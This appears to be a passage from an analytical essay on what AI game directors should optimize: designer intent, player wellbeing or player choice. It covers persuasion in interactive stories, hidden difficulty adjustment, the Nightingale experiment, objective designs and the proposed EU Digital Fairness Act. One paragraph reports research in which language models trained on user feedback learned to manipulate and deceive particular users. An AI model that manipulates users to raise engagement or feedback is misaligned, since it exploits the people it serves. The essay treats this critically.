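PaSSAGE, the Red Riding Hood program, gives the player more influence. Designers write all the branches, but the player's behaviour determines which ones appear, even if another branch would have made a better story. The program has to guess what the behaviour means. A player may attack the wolf because it is blocking the path, and then get more fighting than they wanted. *Adventures of AI Directors Early in the Development of Nightingale* (Yu, Guzdial and colleagues) describes the evidence for PaSSAGE's effectiveness among players in general as inconclusive.

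All these managers depend on events that an author has written or approved, and the author can lose some control when characters invent their own. In simulations by Clerc and colleagues, a manager built from autonomous language-model characters scored 0.04 out of 1 for author intent, while two other designs scored 0.44 and 0.47. However, the measure lowers the score for every invented event, even one that fits the story.

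### When guiding becomes manipulating

The basic difficulty with authored games, as Roberts (2008) explains in *Computational Influence for Training and Entertainment*, is that the freedom that makes a story interactive also threatens the story the author wants to tell. Blocking the player's path protects the story but reduces their freedom. Persuasion seems to avoid this trade-off because it leaves every path open and changes which one the player wants to take.

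*Using Influence and Persuasion to Shape Player Experiences* (Roberts, Furst and colleagues, 2009) reports a pilot study that used techniques from social psychology to guide players' decisions in an online choose-your-own-adventure story. Roberts and Isbell then built systems that generate such influence during play, reported in *Lessons on Using Computationally Generated Influence for Shaping Narrative Experiences* (2014). They drew on Robert Cialdini's book *Influence*, which explains how people respond to cues such as scarcity and authority. When the influence was on, players' stories matched the author's goals more closely, and players reported no significant difference in their sense of control. *I want to slay that dragon* describes a small study that steered players down a chosen path by presenting advice as coming from an expert.

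Players in the study may have felt free because the influence was gentle, which would be reassuring, or because they did not notice it, which would be alarming. The study may also have been unable to detect a small loss of control. If steered players really do feel as free as others, asking players whether they feel free won't reveal the steering. Roberts (2010), in *Computational techniques for reasoning about and shaping player experiences in interactive narratives*, calls players "often unknowing" participants in creating the experience.

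A game can influence players in hidden ways without manipulating them. People who choose a horror game know that somebody arranges the frights, and most wouldn't mind learning afterwards which zombies the director had placed. They have agreed to secrecy about such details, but it is less clear that they have agreed to be persuaded. Suppose an old soldier in the story warns the player not to cross a bridge. If the bridge is unsafe in the story, the player has a good reason to listen. But if the director chose a soldier only because people defer to experts, and would have had him recommend the bridge if the author had preferred it, then it has used the player's trust to produce a choice that the game presents as the player's own.

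Roberts, Riedl and Isbell suggest a harder case, in which a poker program could deal the cards by an algorithm instead of at random, so that the right card arrives at a dramatic moment. The aim is to make the game more interesting, not to help the computer win. They add that players must not notice, because too many coincidences would break the illusion. But a player who believes the deal is random will learn false lessons about their own skill. Advertising the game as a poker drama with an arranged deck would avoid this deception.

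A useful test is whether players would still accept the influence if they understood how it worked. Guiding becomes manipulating when it depends on a misunderstanding that players would object to if they discovered it. The harm is usually small when the choice stays within the story, such as how to deal with a dragon. It is larger when a character the player trusts uses the same authority or scarcity to sell an item or get another hour of play. The designer can no longer defend that influence as part of the story, because it takes the player's real money or time.

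### The Nightingale experiment

Researchers rarely test a director inside a commercial game with the designers' own aims in mind, but Yu and colleagues reported such a test in 2022. Designers at Inflexion Games wanted a director for *Nightingale*, a fantasy game then in development, that would learn which kinds of activity each player preferred and offer more of them. They also wanted it to support players who set their own goals.

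The director controlled a job board that showed three quests at a time. The game had 101 quests of four types: build, craft, kill and acquire. That allows 166,650 different sets of three quests, far too many to try, so the director considered only the 20 possible combinations of types. It used a bandit algorithm, which tries options repeatedly and moves towards those that have earned the most reward. The reward *R* was the number of the three quests that the player accepted. After each visit to the board, the director updated its estimate *Q* of how well a group of similar combinations worked:

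new *Q* = *Q* + α(*R* − *Q*),

where α sets how fast it learns. If *Q* is 1, α is 0.1 and the player accepts two quests, *Q* rises to 1.1. Combinations that shared types with the accepted quests also received credit. To avoid settling too early, the algorithm added a bonus for groups it had rarely tried.

Inflexion tested the director over one weekend with the developers' friends and family, who didn't know about the experiment. The studio randomly assigned players to the director or to a board that picked quests at random, which its designers considered the industry standard. Technical errors switched some players between the two, leaving 75 usable profiles with the director and 133 without.

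Players accepted an average of 28.5 percent of quests with the director and 27.5 percent with the random board, a difference that was not statistically significant. (The paper also gives averages of 12 and 9 percent and does not explain the discrepancy.) Players with the director spent less time in the game, a mean of 211 minutes against 263 and a median of 117 against 171 (*p* = .03). The researchers could link only 16 exit surveys to a version of the board, and the answers were similar in both groups.

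Yu and colleagues offer two explanations for why people played longer with random quests. First, random quests rewarded players only some of the time, and intermittent rewards are known to motivate people strongly. Second, the director was designed for a finished game. In the test version, the killing and crafting activities were underdeveloped and the acquire quests were easiest to complete, so players may not have had real preferences for the director to learn. They could also play alongside the developers, which may have kept some of them in the game regardless of the quests.

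The first explanation matters for the choice of objective. Yu and colleagues used playing time to represent satisfaction, and suggest that intermittent rewards may have given players a better experience. But slot machines also reward people intermittently, and a designer who wanted players to find quests they liked might not count the extra time as a success. The acceptance rate is also flawed, since a player may accept a quest because it is easy, or reject a good one because they already hold the maximum of five. A studio that puts the designer's intention first still has to choose a measure of it, and here two reasonable measures gave conflicting results.

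### Whose intention is it?

A critic can object that designers don't choose their aims freely, because they work for companies with revenue targets, and a manager can ask for an "experience" that sells boosters. Even *Left 4 Dead* had a commercial plan. Booth explains in his slides that replayability keeps people engaged for a long time, which grows the community and brings ongoing sales.

Defenders reply that nearly all popular art has to earn money, and that a commercial motive for making a game doesn't have to become the objective of the software inside it. People at Valve, which published *Left 4 Dead*, decided that an unpredictable horror game would sell, but the game's Director only alternates peaks of intensity with periods of rest. Its rules don't refer to purchases, so it can't withhold rest from a player because that player is likely to spend money. A director trained to increase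 revenue could learn to do that.

This is a good reply for a game that people buy once. It is weaker for a free game that sells help, because its difficulty and prices are designed together. One test is whether the designer would still want a level to be as hard if the game sold no boosters. If so, the difficulty is part of the intended experience. If not, it is there to meet a revenue target, and calling it the designer's intention obscures that. An outsider may struggle to tell which is true, and the designer may not be sure either.

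The comparison with horror films is also limited because many online games have no ending. Making people afraid or frustrated for a while is easier to justify when the author has also decided when it stops. A film is over in two hours. *Left 4 Dead* has safe rooms and finales, and a computer-controlled Survivor can take over when someone needs a break, so leaving doesn't ruin the game for the others.

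### The designer's level at midnight

On this view, how the director should treat the tired player who has failed the same level twelve times depends on why the level is hard. If the designer wanted players to feel proud of solving a difficult puzzle, the director should leave the level alone or give a hint that the designer wrote. It should not secretly arrange an easy board, since the player would then be proud of something the program did. A designer who cares more about pacing might ask for a rest after so many failures, perhaps a story scene or a gentler level, as *Left 4 Dead* gives players time to recover.

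The director would not offer the booster unless buying help was part of an experience the designer could honestly defend. It also would not suggest going to bed for the sake of tomorrow's work, because this view leaves that decision to the player. But the designer might suggest a break for the sake of the puzzle, because a level that is maddening late at night may be enjoyable to solve the next morning.

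## The case for optimizing wellbeing

People who put wellbeing first argue that an AI game director has a duty of care because it can detect that someone is still playing at two in the morning and adapt what comes next to suit them. A novelist can't see who is still reading or change a printed book for one reader, so nobody expects novelists to worry about how late their readers stay up. In their view, software that adapts to one person, and draws on more information than that person has, should work for that person's good, or at least not against it.

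The information gap between a game company and its players can be large. *AI Native Games* (2026), a survey of games built around AI models, points out that a model can learn what a player likes, fears, avoids and buys. A companion character could then pressure the player to return, or the story could tailor its cliffhangers to that player's weaknesses. *Digital Fairness Act* (Albert, Sax and Helberger, 2026), a policy brief on a planned European Union law, argues that companies that profit from users' time, attention and money have interests that conflict with their users'. It argues that consumer law should treat exploiting this imbalance as a failure of professional diligence. This duty not to exploit people would be weaker than a duty to make their lives better.

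A second argument is that people buy entertainment because they expect it to improve their lives, if only by making a dull evening pleasant. Playing takes time they could spend on other things, so a studio that maximizes hours played is maximizing part of what players give up. Few people would choose a game they knew would leave them worse off overall, even among those who play out of curiosity or love of a challenge and never think about their wellbeing.

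The third argument is that a director whose objective leaves out harm will choose a harmful change over a harmless one whenever it brings in even slightly more play, even if nobody at the studio wanted that. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports that language models trained on feedback from simulated users developed harmful behaviour aimed at particular users. Simulated users can't show how often this would happen with real ones, but in a game, such a strategy could badly hurt a few players while barely changing the averages a studio watches.

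### What players need from a game

Most research on wellbeing in games uses self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed to explain motivation. It holds that an activity does people good to the extent that it satisfies three needs:

- autonomy, the sense of doing something willingly, out of interest or because it matters to you;
- competence, the sense of being effective at something challenging;
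- relatedness, the sense of connection with other people.

Autonomy depends more on whether players act willingly than on how many options they have. A player who enjoys following a linear story can feel autonomous, while one with thirty daily tasks to choose from may feel pressured to do them all.

*The Motivational Pull of Video Games* (Ryan, Rigby and Przybylski, 2006) applied the theory to games and introduced a questionnaire, the Player Experience of Need Satisfaction scale (PENS). Players rate statements from 1 to 7. The competence statements cover how capable they felt and whether the game kept them alert without overwhelming them. The autonomy statements cover whether they did things out of interest, and feeling controlled or pressured lowers the score. Other statements cover the sense of being inside the game's world and how easily players remembered the controls. In the version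 used in *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being* (Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski, 2021), people who played with others also rate whether they found the relationships they formed in the game fulfilling.

In the first of their four studies, Ryan and colleagues had 89 students play *Super Mario 64* for 20 minutes. On average, the students felt less energetic afterwards, and their mood and self-esteem did not change. But those who had felt competent showed better changes in both than those who had not. The students could then continue with *Mario* or switch to another game. Mood and self-esteem had risen among the 31 who continued and fallen among the 54 who switched. Since the researchers did not vary how competent anyone felt, the study can't show that feeling competent caused the improvement. A student who was enjoying the afternoon anyway might have rated everything higher.

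*A Motivational Model of Video Game Engagement* (Przybylski, Rigby and Ryan, 2010) attributes both the appeal of games and their effects on wellbeing to how well they satisfy players' needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness. In a survey of an online community of multiplayer gamers by the same researchers, satisfaction of each need independently predicted both enjoyment and future play. A director can support these needs through features listed in the Center for Self-Determination Theory's *Player Experience of Needs Satisfaction (PENS)*, such as clear feedback, a choice of goals and strategies, and chances to cooperate.

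If the same experiences make people feel better and want to play more, studios would lose little by pursuing wellbeing. Flow theory once led people to hope for something similar. However, a studio could also satisfy players' psychological needs purely to keep them playing. And a player who wins on a secretly easy board may report feeling competent without having improved at the game.

The PENS does not separately measure need frustration, which may matter more than need satisfaction for preventing harm. Luján-Barrera et al. (2025), who validated scales with adolescents in Spain, consider need frustration a potential risk factor for gaming disorder, the World Health Organization's diagnosis for play that a person cannot control and that seriously impairs their life. A newer questionnaire also measures frustration, but in *Basic Needs in Games (BANG)*, the Center for Self-Determination Theory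 no longer recommends it because later research found that it lacked predictive validity.

### Which kind of wellbeing a director can change

"Wellbeing" can mean how someone feels this minute, how well a session satisfied their needs, or how satisfied they are with their life. One can rise while another falls. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes an athlete who is in physical discomfort while setting a personal record and is proud of it. It contrasts the athlete with someone who enjoys scrolling through social media and eating snacks while knowing that neither is good for them. The horror game *Nevermind* deliberately makes players feel worse in the moment by adding dangers as their stress rises.

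A director can change momentary feelings within seconds by changing the next fight. It can plausibly affect need satisfaction too, because much of what satisfies those needs is part of the game. Life satisfaction is much harder for it to affect, since that depends on health, money, work and other people. In *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being*, Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues (2025) judged it unlikely that playing meaningfully affects wellbeing for more than two hours afterwards, although their tests could not rule out a longer effect.

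A director probably has more power to damage someone's life than to improve it. It can contribute to a player losing a night's sleep before an exam or spending the rent money, but its choice of quests won't repair a marriage. In *Technology evaluations are associated with psychological need satisfaction across different spheres*, Burnell, Peters and colleagues (2023) therefore measure needs separately in different areas of experience. A game may satisfy the need for competence during play but undermine it at work the next morning, and a questionnaire about only the session would miss the second effect.

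### Three ways to write it into the objective

Suppose that for each change *a* a director can estimate the engagement *E*(*a*) it will bring, its benefit to the player *B*(*a*) and its harm *H*(*a*). Net wellbeing is *W*(*a*) = *B*(*a*) − *H*(*a*). A studio could then tell the director to choose:

- the change with the highest *W*(*a*), which makes wellbeing the sole objective;
- the change with the highest *E*(*a*) + λ*W*(*a*), where the weight λ is the number of hours of play the studio would give up for one point of wellbeing;
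- the change with the highest *E*(*a*) among those whose estimated harm *H*(*a*) does not exceed a ceiling.

The table uses invented numbers to show a director choosing what to offer a player late in the evening. Engagement is expected hours of play over the next month, λ is 1, and the ceiling on harm is 3.

| Offer | Engagement | Benefit | Harm | Net wellbeing | Weighted score | Under the ceiling? |
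|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bonus that expires at midnight | 20 | 2 | 8 | −6 | 14 | No |
| A long group battle, starting now | 18 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 18 | No |
| A short quest | 14 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 16 | Yes |
| An end to the current quest and a suggestion to stop | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 15 | Yes |

The director offers the bonus if it optimizes only engagement, suggests stopping if it optimizes only wellbeing, chooses the group battle if it uses the weighted score, and chooses the short quest if it applies the ceiling.

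In the weighted version, enough engagement can outweigh harm. If λ is below one third, the director goes back to the expiring bonus, and if it is above 1.6, the director suggests stopping. No value of λ makes it choose the short quest. With the ceiling, no amount of extra play can justify more than 3 points of harm, but within that limit the director ignores wellbeing. If someone added an offer with 15 hours of play, no benefit and 3 points of harm, the director would choose it over the quest.

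Optimizing *W* alone gives the studio's income no weight. It also relies most heavily on the estimates, because the director will favor whatever a faulty measure of wellbeing overrates. A ceiling needs only a rough estimate of serious harm, but it must apply to each player separately. A change that does 50 points of harm to one player in a hundred and none to the others has an average harm of 0.5, so it would easily pass a test based on averages.

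*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) analyzes a rule similar to the ceiling, applied to recommendations for everyday activities and travel. Its system removes options whose expected welfare falls below a threshold, ranks the rest by engagement, and recommends nothing if no option passes. Under the study's assumptions, the best threshold for users lies between the loosest and the strictest, so tightening the filter too far makes users worse off. A game studio could build such a filter into β, the function in Thue and Bulitko's notation that lists the permitted rule sets.

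Players who can't see what an AI director is doing are much less able to protect themselves by leaving a harmful game. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) discusses an earlier model in which a company maximizes revenue as long as users expect to gain from staying. That model assumes users have perfect foresight about the app's intentions, which these players lack.

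### The same model can protect or exploit

A ceiling on harm requires a player model that can identify who is at risk. In *The Ethics of AI in Games*, Melhart, Togelius and colleagues (2023), researchers at the game-AI company modl.ai, note that methods for predicting which players will leave can also find "whales" (very heavy spenders). They add that a model of a player's emotions can be used to time an offer for when the player is most likely to buy. Similar models could detect signs of addiction, such as using the game to manage mood or responding less and less to the same rewards. The studio could then flag that player as at risk.

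The two uses may differ only in what the director does with the estimate. A studio that can identify players who struggle to stop has also identified some of the people who would play the most in response to an expiring bonus. This is a good reason to choose the objective before building the model. Melhart and colleagues also think studios should clearly explain to players any use of detected emotions to sell things. They treat changes within the game differently, because fully disclosing those can spoil the experience.

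Recent proposals outside game direction take a similar approach. Anderson and colleagues want companies that run language models to offer at least one widely available mode that optimizes for long-term wellbeing and that users could choose to turn on. Its training would pursue several aims at once and explicitly limit failures such as manipulation, combining the weighted and constrained versions. *The AI Wave and the Reinvention of Game Discovery* (2026) proposes that game recommendation systems that model players should maximize the fit between game and player instead of engagement. None of these proposals includes evidence that a game director built this way leaves players better off.

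### Who decides what is good for an adult at play?

An adult who plays until two in the morning may have decided that the evening is worth a tired day at work. A director that steers this person towards bed replaces their judgement with the studio's. Philosophers also disagree about what wellbeing is. If it is pleasure, the director should make the game more enjoyable, but if it is the fulfilment of human potential, as Aristotle's followers hold, the director might suggest learning the piano instead. It seems presumptuous for a games company to settle that question for millions of customers. Johannes and colleagues make a related point about governments, warning that needless regulation of play would restrict people's rights to play and to express themselves.

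The director already steers players, and choosing engagement is also a decision about how they should spend their evening. This only partly answers the objection, because it is possible to influence people without claiming to know what is good for them, as a baker does when selling someone a cake.

A better reply to the charge of paternalism is that declining to push players is different from blocking their choices. If a director leaves out a bonus that expires at midnight, players can still play as long as they like, but without an extra reason to stay that the studio invented. A ceiling on harm mostly rules out this kind of pressure, so the charge has little force against it. The charge is much stronger against a director that secretly makes the game duller after 11 p.m., or ends a session because it predicts the player will regret continuing.

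The director can also use the player's own standards. Anderson and colleagues propose a mode in which the system would explain any pushback in terms of the user's stated goals, and the user could overrule it. Ballou and colleagues found that wellbeing was associated with how well players felt gaming fit into their lives, which a director could occasionally ask about. The review *Health Benefits of Video Games in Adolescents and Young Adults* describes a study that linked a freely chosen passion for games with greater life satisfaction, and a compulsive one with more distress. Two people who play forty hours a week may therefore need different treatment, and their answers would be a better guide than the number of hours.

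Letting people opt in weakens the objection further, although Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels still steer users. Someone who plays compulsively may also never turn the protection on. Looking after players well requires personal information, too. A director can't protect a player's sleep without data on when they sleep, and some adults would reasonably prefer a game that collects less information about them and leaves them alone.

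### Bedtime as part of the objective

When the player has failed the same level twelve times by midnight, a director that optimizes only for wellbeing would probably suggest stopping and promise to save their progress. If the player wanted to go on, it could openly offer an easier version. A director that optimizes for engagement within a limit on harm would not sell the booster to a tired, frustrated player or arrange another near-miss. It would choose among the remaining options by engagement, and might well pick the secretly easy board that EA's method favours.

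Both directors have to guess whether the player needs to get up early. The player could be a nurse who works nights, or someone on the first evening of a holiday. This uncertainty is a reason for a director to suggest stopping only once, make the suggestion easy to dismiss, and accept the player's answer.

Even a gentle suggestion to stop can backfire. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform that, between one and five in the morning, showed a random group of users videos of celebrities encouraging them to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and total use by 2.18 percent during the campaign week, and use stayed higher for weeks afterward. The paper attributes this to the recommendation system, which had underestimated how much many users liked celebrity videos, learned this from their response to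 the reminders, and then showed them more such content. A game director that still optimizes engagement could likewise learn to use a charming bedtime scene to keep players awake.

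## The case for player control within legal limits

The three views so far all let the operator choose what a director pursues. Even a studio that puts wellbeing first has to guess whether the person still playing at two in the morning has work the next day. Defenders of player control want the player to settle such questions. They think players should know that a director is running, choose what it aims at and be able to turn it off, and that the law should ban the worst options for everyone.

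Players experience both the enjoyment and the lost sleep, and they know things about their own lives that telemetry doesn't record. They also want different things. One person wants a puzzle that takes a week to solve, and another wants to finish the story before bed, so any single objective will suit one of them badly. Defenders of choice add that adults are entitled to decide how to use their free time, even if they use it badly.

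In Thue and Bulitko's notation, where β lists the rule sets that the designers permit, the director would choose

*P*ₜ₊₁ = arg max *r*ₖ, over all *P* in β(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ∩ *C* ∩ *L*.

Here *k* is the aim the player picked, *C* is the set of changes the player allows, and *L* is the set the law allows. A player might choose "a hard but fair fight" as the aim and exclude secret help and late-night offers from *C*. If the player turns the director off, the only option left in *C* is to keep the rules as they are.

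Players pick *k* from a menu that the studio still writes, and a vague label such as "balanced" could hide almost any objective. Players who never open the menu get the default, so somebody still has to choose an objective for them.

### Consent to changes nobody sees

Electronic Arts wanted adjustments that players would have trouble noticing. In the patent application, Aghdaie and colleagues describe methods that "may not be detectable or are more difficult to detect by users" than existing ones. They contrast these with racing games that speed up a player's car when it falls behind and slow it down when it leads. Players can notice this "rubber band effect" because the car behaves inconsistently. Ordinary difficulty levels are also limited because a studio can build only a few, and a player may find one part of a game hard and another easy at the same setting.

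EA also recognizes in the application that some people prefer the hardest setting however often they lose. Its system would detect this preference by tracking players. A defender of choice would ask them instead, because repeated attempts at a hard level look much the same in telemetry whether the player loves the challenge or just can't bear to leave it unfinished.

Players can consent to a system of changes without noticing each one, as they do with the planned scares in a horror game, but they need to know that the system exists. The game must therefore state plainly what the director records, what it can change and what it is designed to achieve, and it must let players refuse these changes and still play.

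When a studio describes its AI director to players, it is most likely to leave out the director's aim. A studio could describe a director that maximizes rounds played by saying "This game adjusts its puzzles to suit you," and many people would agree to that. Some of them would refuse if the studio instead said "This game adjusts its puzzles so that you play more of them," even though the software is the same. Agreeing to the first description therefore doesn't count as consent to the aim it omits. Disclosing the aim deep in the terms of service doesn't solve this if players must accept every term or give up the game.

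Consent is harder in multiplayer games, because one person's setting affects other people's matches. If everyone on a losing streak could ask for a beatable opponent, other players would have to lose those matches. A studio can explain how it matches players and offer separate queues, but it can't give each player a veto. Separate queues also make waits longer, because each queue has fewer players.

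### Does telling players spoil the effect?

Xue and colleagues kept EA's director hidden because they expected visible help to spoil players' sense of accomplishment. The experiments on this are small, and their results are mixed.

In *How to Present Game Difficulty Choices?*, Smeddinck, Mandryk and colleagues (2016) compared automatic difficulty adjustment with choices players made in a menu or through their actions in the game. Forty people played a casual game in the first study, and the second used a modified version of the commercial game *flOw*. The type of adjustment affected how autonomous players felt but had little effect on the rest of their experience. Most players said they preferred to set the difficulty themselves.

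Hidden balancing worked better than open balancing when two people played against each other. In *Effects of Balancing for Physical Abilities on Player Performance, Experience and Self-Esteem in Exergames* (2014), Gerling, Miller and colleagues had pairs play a dance game that compensated for differences in ability. Open balancing, of the kind common in commercial games, lowered players' self-esteem and their sense of connection with each other. Hidden balancing improved self-esteem and narrowed the gap in scores.

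Telling players that a game has an AI director can also improve their experience, even when it doesn't have one. Denisova and Cairns (2015), in *The Placebo Effect in Digital Games*, told players that a survival game was using adaptive AI when it wasn't. The players felt more immersed when they believed the game was using it.

The dance study shows that disclosure can have a downside, but a visible handicap in front of a rival is more embarrassing than a line in the settings of a puzzle game that someone plays alone. The placebo study shows why a fair test needs four groups, to vary both whether the game adjusts and whether players are told that it does. Otherwise researchers could mistake the effect of hearing about a director for the effect of the director itself. Players in the three studies were never told that a director was trying to keep them playing, which is the disclosure studios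 have most reason to fear.

A studio could offer the easier board openly and still protect players' pride by marking unassisted wins separately, so that players who refuse help get credit for winning without it.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

This view also relies on law, because choice gives little protection to players who can't tell what an option does, and children need more protection than a settings menu gives them. The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It has not become law, and the European Parliament and the member states can still change it.

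The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices was written before in-app purchases and the attention economy. The Commission's proposal would replace it with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and another recent one from the Commission, the KIDS Act, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

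Five articles matter most for game directors. The table draws on *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026), *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (Petrov, 2026), and the leaked draft described in *EU's draft Digital Fairness Act takes aim at loot boxes, virtual currencies* (Mobilegamer.biz, 2026).

| Article | Rule for adults | Rule for under-18s |
|---|---|---|
| 10: manipulative interfaces | No interface likely to deceive or manipulate | The same |
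| 14: virtual currencies | The game shows what each item is worth in real money | Paid currency also stays off until a parent approves |
| 15: paid random rewards | The game shows the odds and lets players switch the rewards off | No sales |
| 16: pay-to-win and pay-to-progress | No ban | No sales, including paid ways past artificial difficulty walls |
| 17: features that encourage compulsive or excessive use | Players can switch them off | Not available unless a parent approves |

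The last entry for under-18s comes from Mobilegamer.biz's *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (2026). The other accounts of Article 17 describe only the off switch.

The bans in Articles 15 and 16 would apply when a company is reasonably certain that a player is under 18, or when it aims the game at minors. In the leaked draft, a game could count as aimed at minors if its age rating suits under-18s, and minors would count as a significant part of its audience if they made up at least 25 percent of it. Companies would not have to collect extra personal data to find out who is playing.

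Two further rules would make the off switches harder to evade. Any breach of the new digital rules would automatically count as an unfair practice. Article 29 would also ban interface designs that undermine compliance, which could cover an off switch hidden deep in a game's menus.

In the largest cross-border cases, the Commission itself could investigate a company and fine it up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. National authorities handling cross-border cases would need the power to impose fines of at least 4 percent of turnover in the countries concerned. The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force, a date that depends on how long Parliament and the member states take to agree.

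### Would it reach a hidden director?

*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions as covered by Article 17. Petrov also lists notifications that the player did not trigger. Adaptive difficulty is not among these examples, though the Commission could extend the list later.

A regulator might argue that a director built to maximize rounds encourages excessive use. That argument is weak for EA's director, because the average increase was small, unless most of it came from a few people who already played too much. The argument would be even weaker for a system such as Hamlet, which doesn't aim to increase playing time. Article 17 would therefore probably not cover most hidden difficulty adjustment unless the Commission added it.

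Article 10 fits some cases better. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". Tricking someone into playing on could therefore matter legally even if they buy nothing. But a puzzle's difficulty is not obviously part of an interface, and keeping a method secret is not always deceptive.

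The case would be much stronger against a game that secretly made a level harder, let players blame themselves for losing, and then sold them a booster. If the company knew the player was under 18, Article 16 would probably prohibit the sale without anyone having to prove what the player believed.

Article 17 is more likely to cover an LLM game master when it plays a companion. *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report on the draft, describes a right to switch off AI features that simulate human relationships to keep people interacting. That would clearly include a character who begs the player not to log off, but probably not a narrator who describes a cave, although the same model may play both parts. If the model runs the whole game, switching it off ends the game, so a useful switch would have to stop the begging but keep the character.

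### Rules outside the proposal

The EU already has a narrower ban in force. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also prohibits AI systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, with the same threshold of harm. Getting someone to play a few extra rounds of a puzzle game would almost certainly fall below that threshold, but a director that learned to persuade a compulsive spender to spend their savings might meet it.

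The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used general consumer law and children's privacy law against game companies. In 2022 Epic Games agreed to pay $245 million over charges that *Fortnite*'s confusing button layout led players to buy things they didn't want, and another $275 million over children's privacy. In January 2025 the company behind *Genshin Impact* agreed to pay $20 million over charges that included misleading players about the cost and odds of rare prizes. It also agreed not to sell loot boxes to players under 16 without a parent's consent.

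Neither case concerned adaptive difficulty, but the FTC can act against deceptive claims whatever technology they involve. A studio could face a similar charge if it told players that its AI director ignored their spending when the director used it.

The United Kingdom relies on the industry to act. On 4 December 2026 the government published a four-point plan on loot boxes, after a survey in which 45 percent of children had spent money on them. The plan covers better age checks, greater awareness of the risks, clearer information, and monitoring and reporting (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections*, 2026). The government wants no child to have access to loot boxes without a parent's informed permission. Ukie, the trade body for UK games companies, agreed to lead the work. The plan is not legislation, and it doesn't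 cover adaptive difficulty.

Since June 2026 PEGI, the rating system that most of Europe uses, has also given games with paid random items a rating of at least 16. The football game *EA Sports FC* moved up from PEGI 3 as a result. Petrov points out that if the proposed EU law counts every game rated below PEGI 18 as aimed at minors, a game rated PEGI 16 for its loot boxes couldn't sell them at all. To keep selling them to adults, its publisher would in practice need a PEGI 18 rating.

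### Too much law or too little?

Video Games Europe and the European Games Developer Federation, two trade bodies, called the Commission's proposal "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate". They predict fewer games and less choice for players, and argue that the act would undermine age ratings, parental controls and spending tools that already work. In Mobilegamer.biz's *Supercell and King bosses warn EU's Digital Fairness Act could hurt players* (2026), the president of King, which makes *Candy Crush Saga*, warns of "dramatic consequences" for Europe's more than 1,000 mobile studios.

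The German trade body, game, objects that the proposal imposes the same bans on 6- and 17-year-olds. The criticism is fair, because a 17-year-old has far more need to practise managing money and far more ability to do it. Separate rules for teenagers could address this, but companies would need to know players' ages more precisely, and so collect more information about them.

Before the proposal appeared, DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association for technology companies, argued that weak enforcement caused the problems and that Europe should enforce its existing laws before adding more. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, agrees that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but she supports new rules. She argues that the practices spread because regulators have had to prove unfairness through complex assessments, and that a list of banned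 tricks would be easier to enforce.

The Commission estimates that the act would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of their lost time, and that complying would cost businesses €678 million a year. The harm estimate depends on how much of people's time online counts as lost, which defenders of engagement dispute. The cost estimate leaves out much of what worries free-to-play studios, because they would lose income when players use an off switch, on top of the cost of adding it.

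European Digital Rights also makes the opposite complaint, that the proposal requires too little of companies. Domínguez de Olazábal compares the off switches to cookie banners, which gave people a formal choice and then wore them out with it. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn off attention-maximizing features by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58 percent wanted these features to be opt-in.

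The European consumer organization BEUC also wanted more. Its position paper *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025) asked for features that may cause addiction-like behaviour to be off by default, and for a ban on premium currencies and paid loot boxes with no exception for adults. BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) added pay-to-win to the proposed bans. BEUC still welcomed the proposal when it came out.

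The default setting can greatly change how many players a feature harms. Suppose a feature would harm 100 of every 1,000 players, and 10 percent of players, harmed or not, ever change a setting. If the feature starts on and the harmed players who change a setting turn it off, 10 of the 100 avoid the harm. If it starts off and the same 10 turn it on, the other 90 avoid the harm, but most of the players who would have enjoyed the feature harmlessly never see it.

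That downside is small for a daily streak or a character who pleads with players to stay, and larger for help that keeps beginners from giving up. It would therefore make sense for features that pressure players to be off by default, and for the game to ask about difficulty when someone first plays, without preselecting an answer. The player then makes a real choice once and doesn't have to search for a setting.

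This would also mean that legal bans don't have to address every problem. A law can forbid selling loot boxes to children, but it can't account for how often a particular adult wants help with a puzzle. Players can decide that for themselves, provided they don't also have to find and turn off every manipulative feature a studio invents.

### The player's own rules at midnight

When the tired player has failed the same level twelve times, the director would first check what they had asked for. If they had chosen no offers after 11 p.m. and no secret help, it would not mention the booster or arrange an easier board. If they had asked to be left alone with a maddening level, it would leave them alone. If they had left no instructions, it could ask once whether they wanted to try again, take an easier version or stop for the night.

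If the proposal became law, the company could not sell a paid way past an artificial difficulty wall to a player it knew was 15. It could still sell the booster to an adult, with the price in real money beside the price in coins.

Being tired would probably not give an adult extra legal protection. The proposal recognizes that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable, but these must be "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", and an ordinary late night seems unlikely to qualify. Article 13 would restrict personalized prices likely to harm vulnerable people, but a studio could probably still offer a tired adult a midnight discount.

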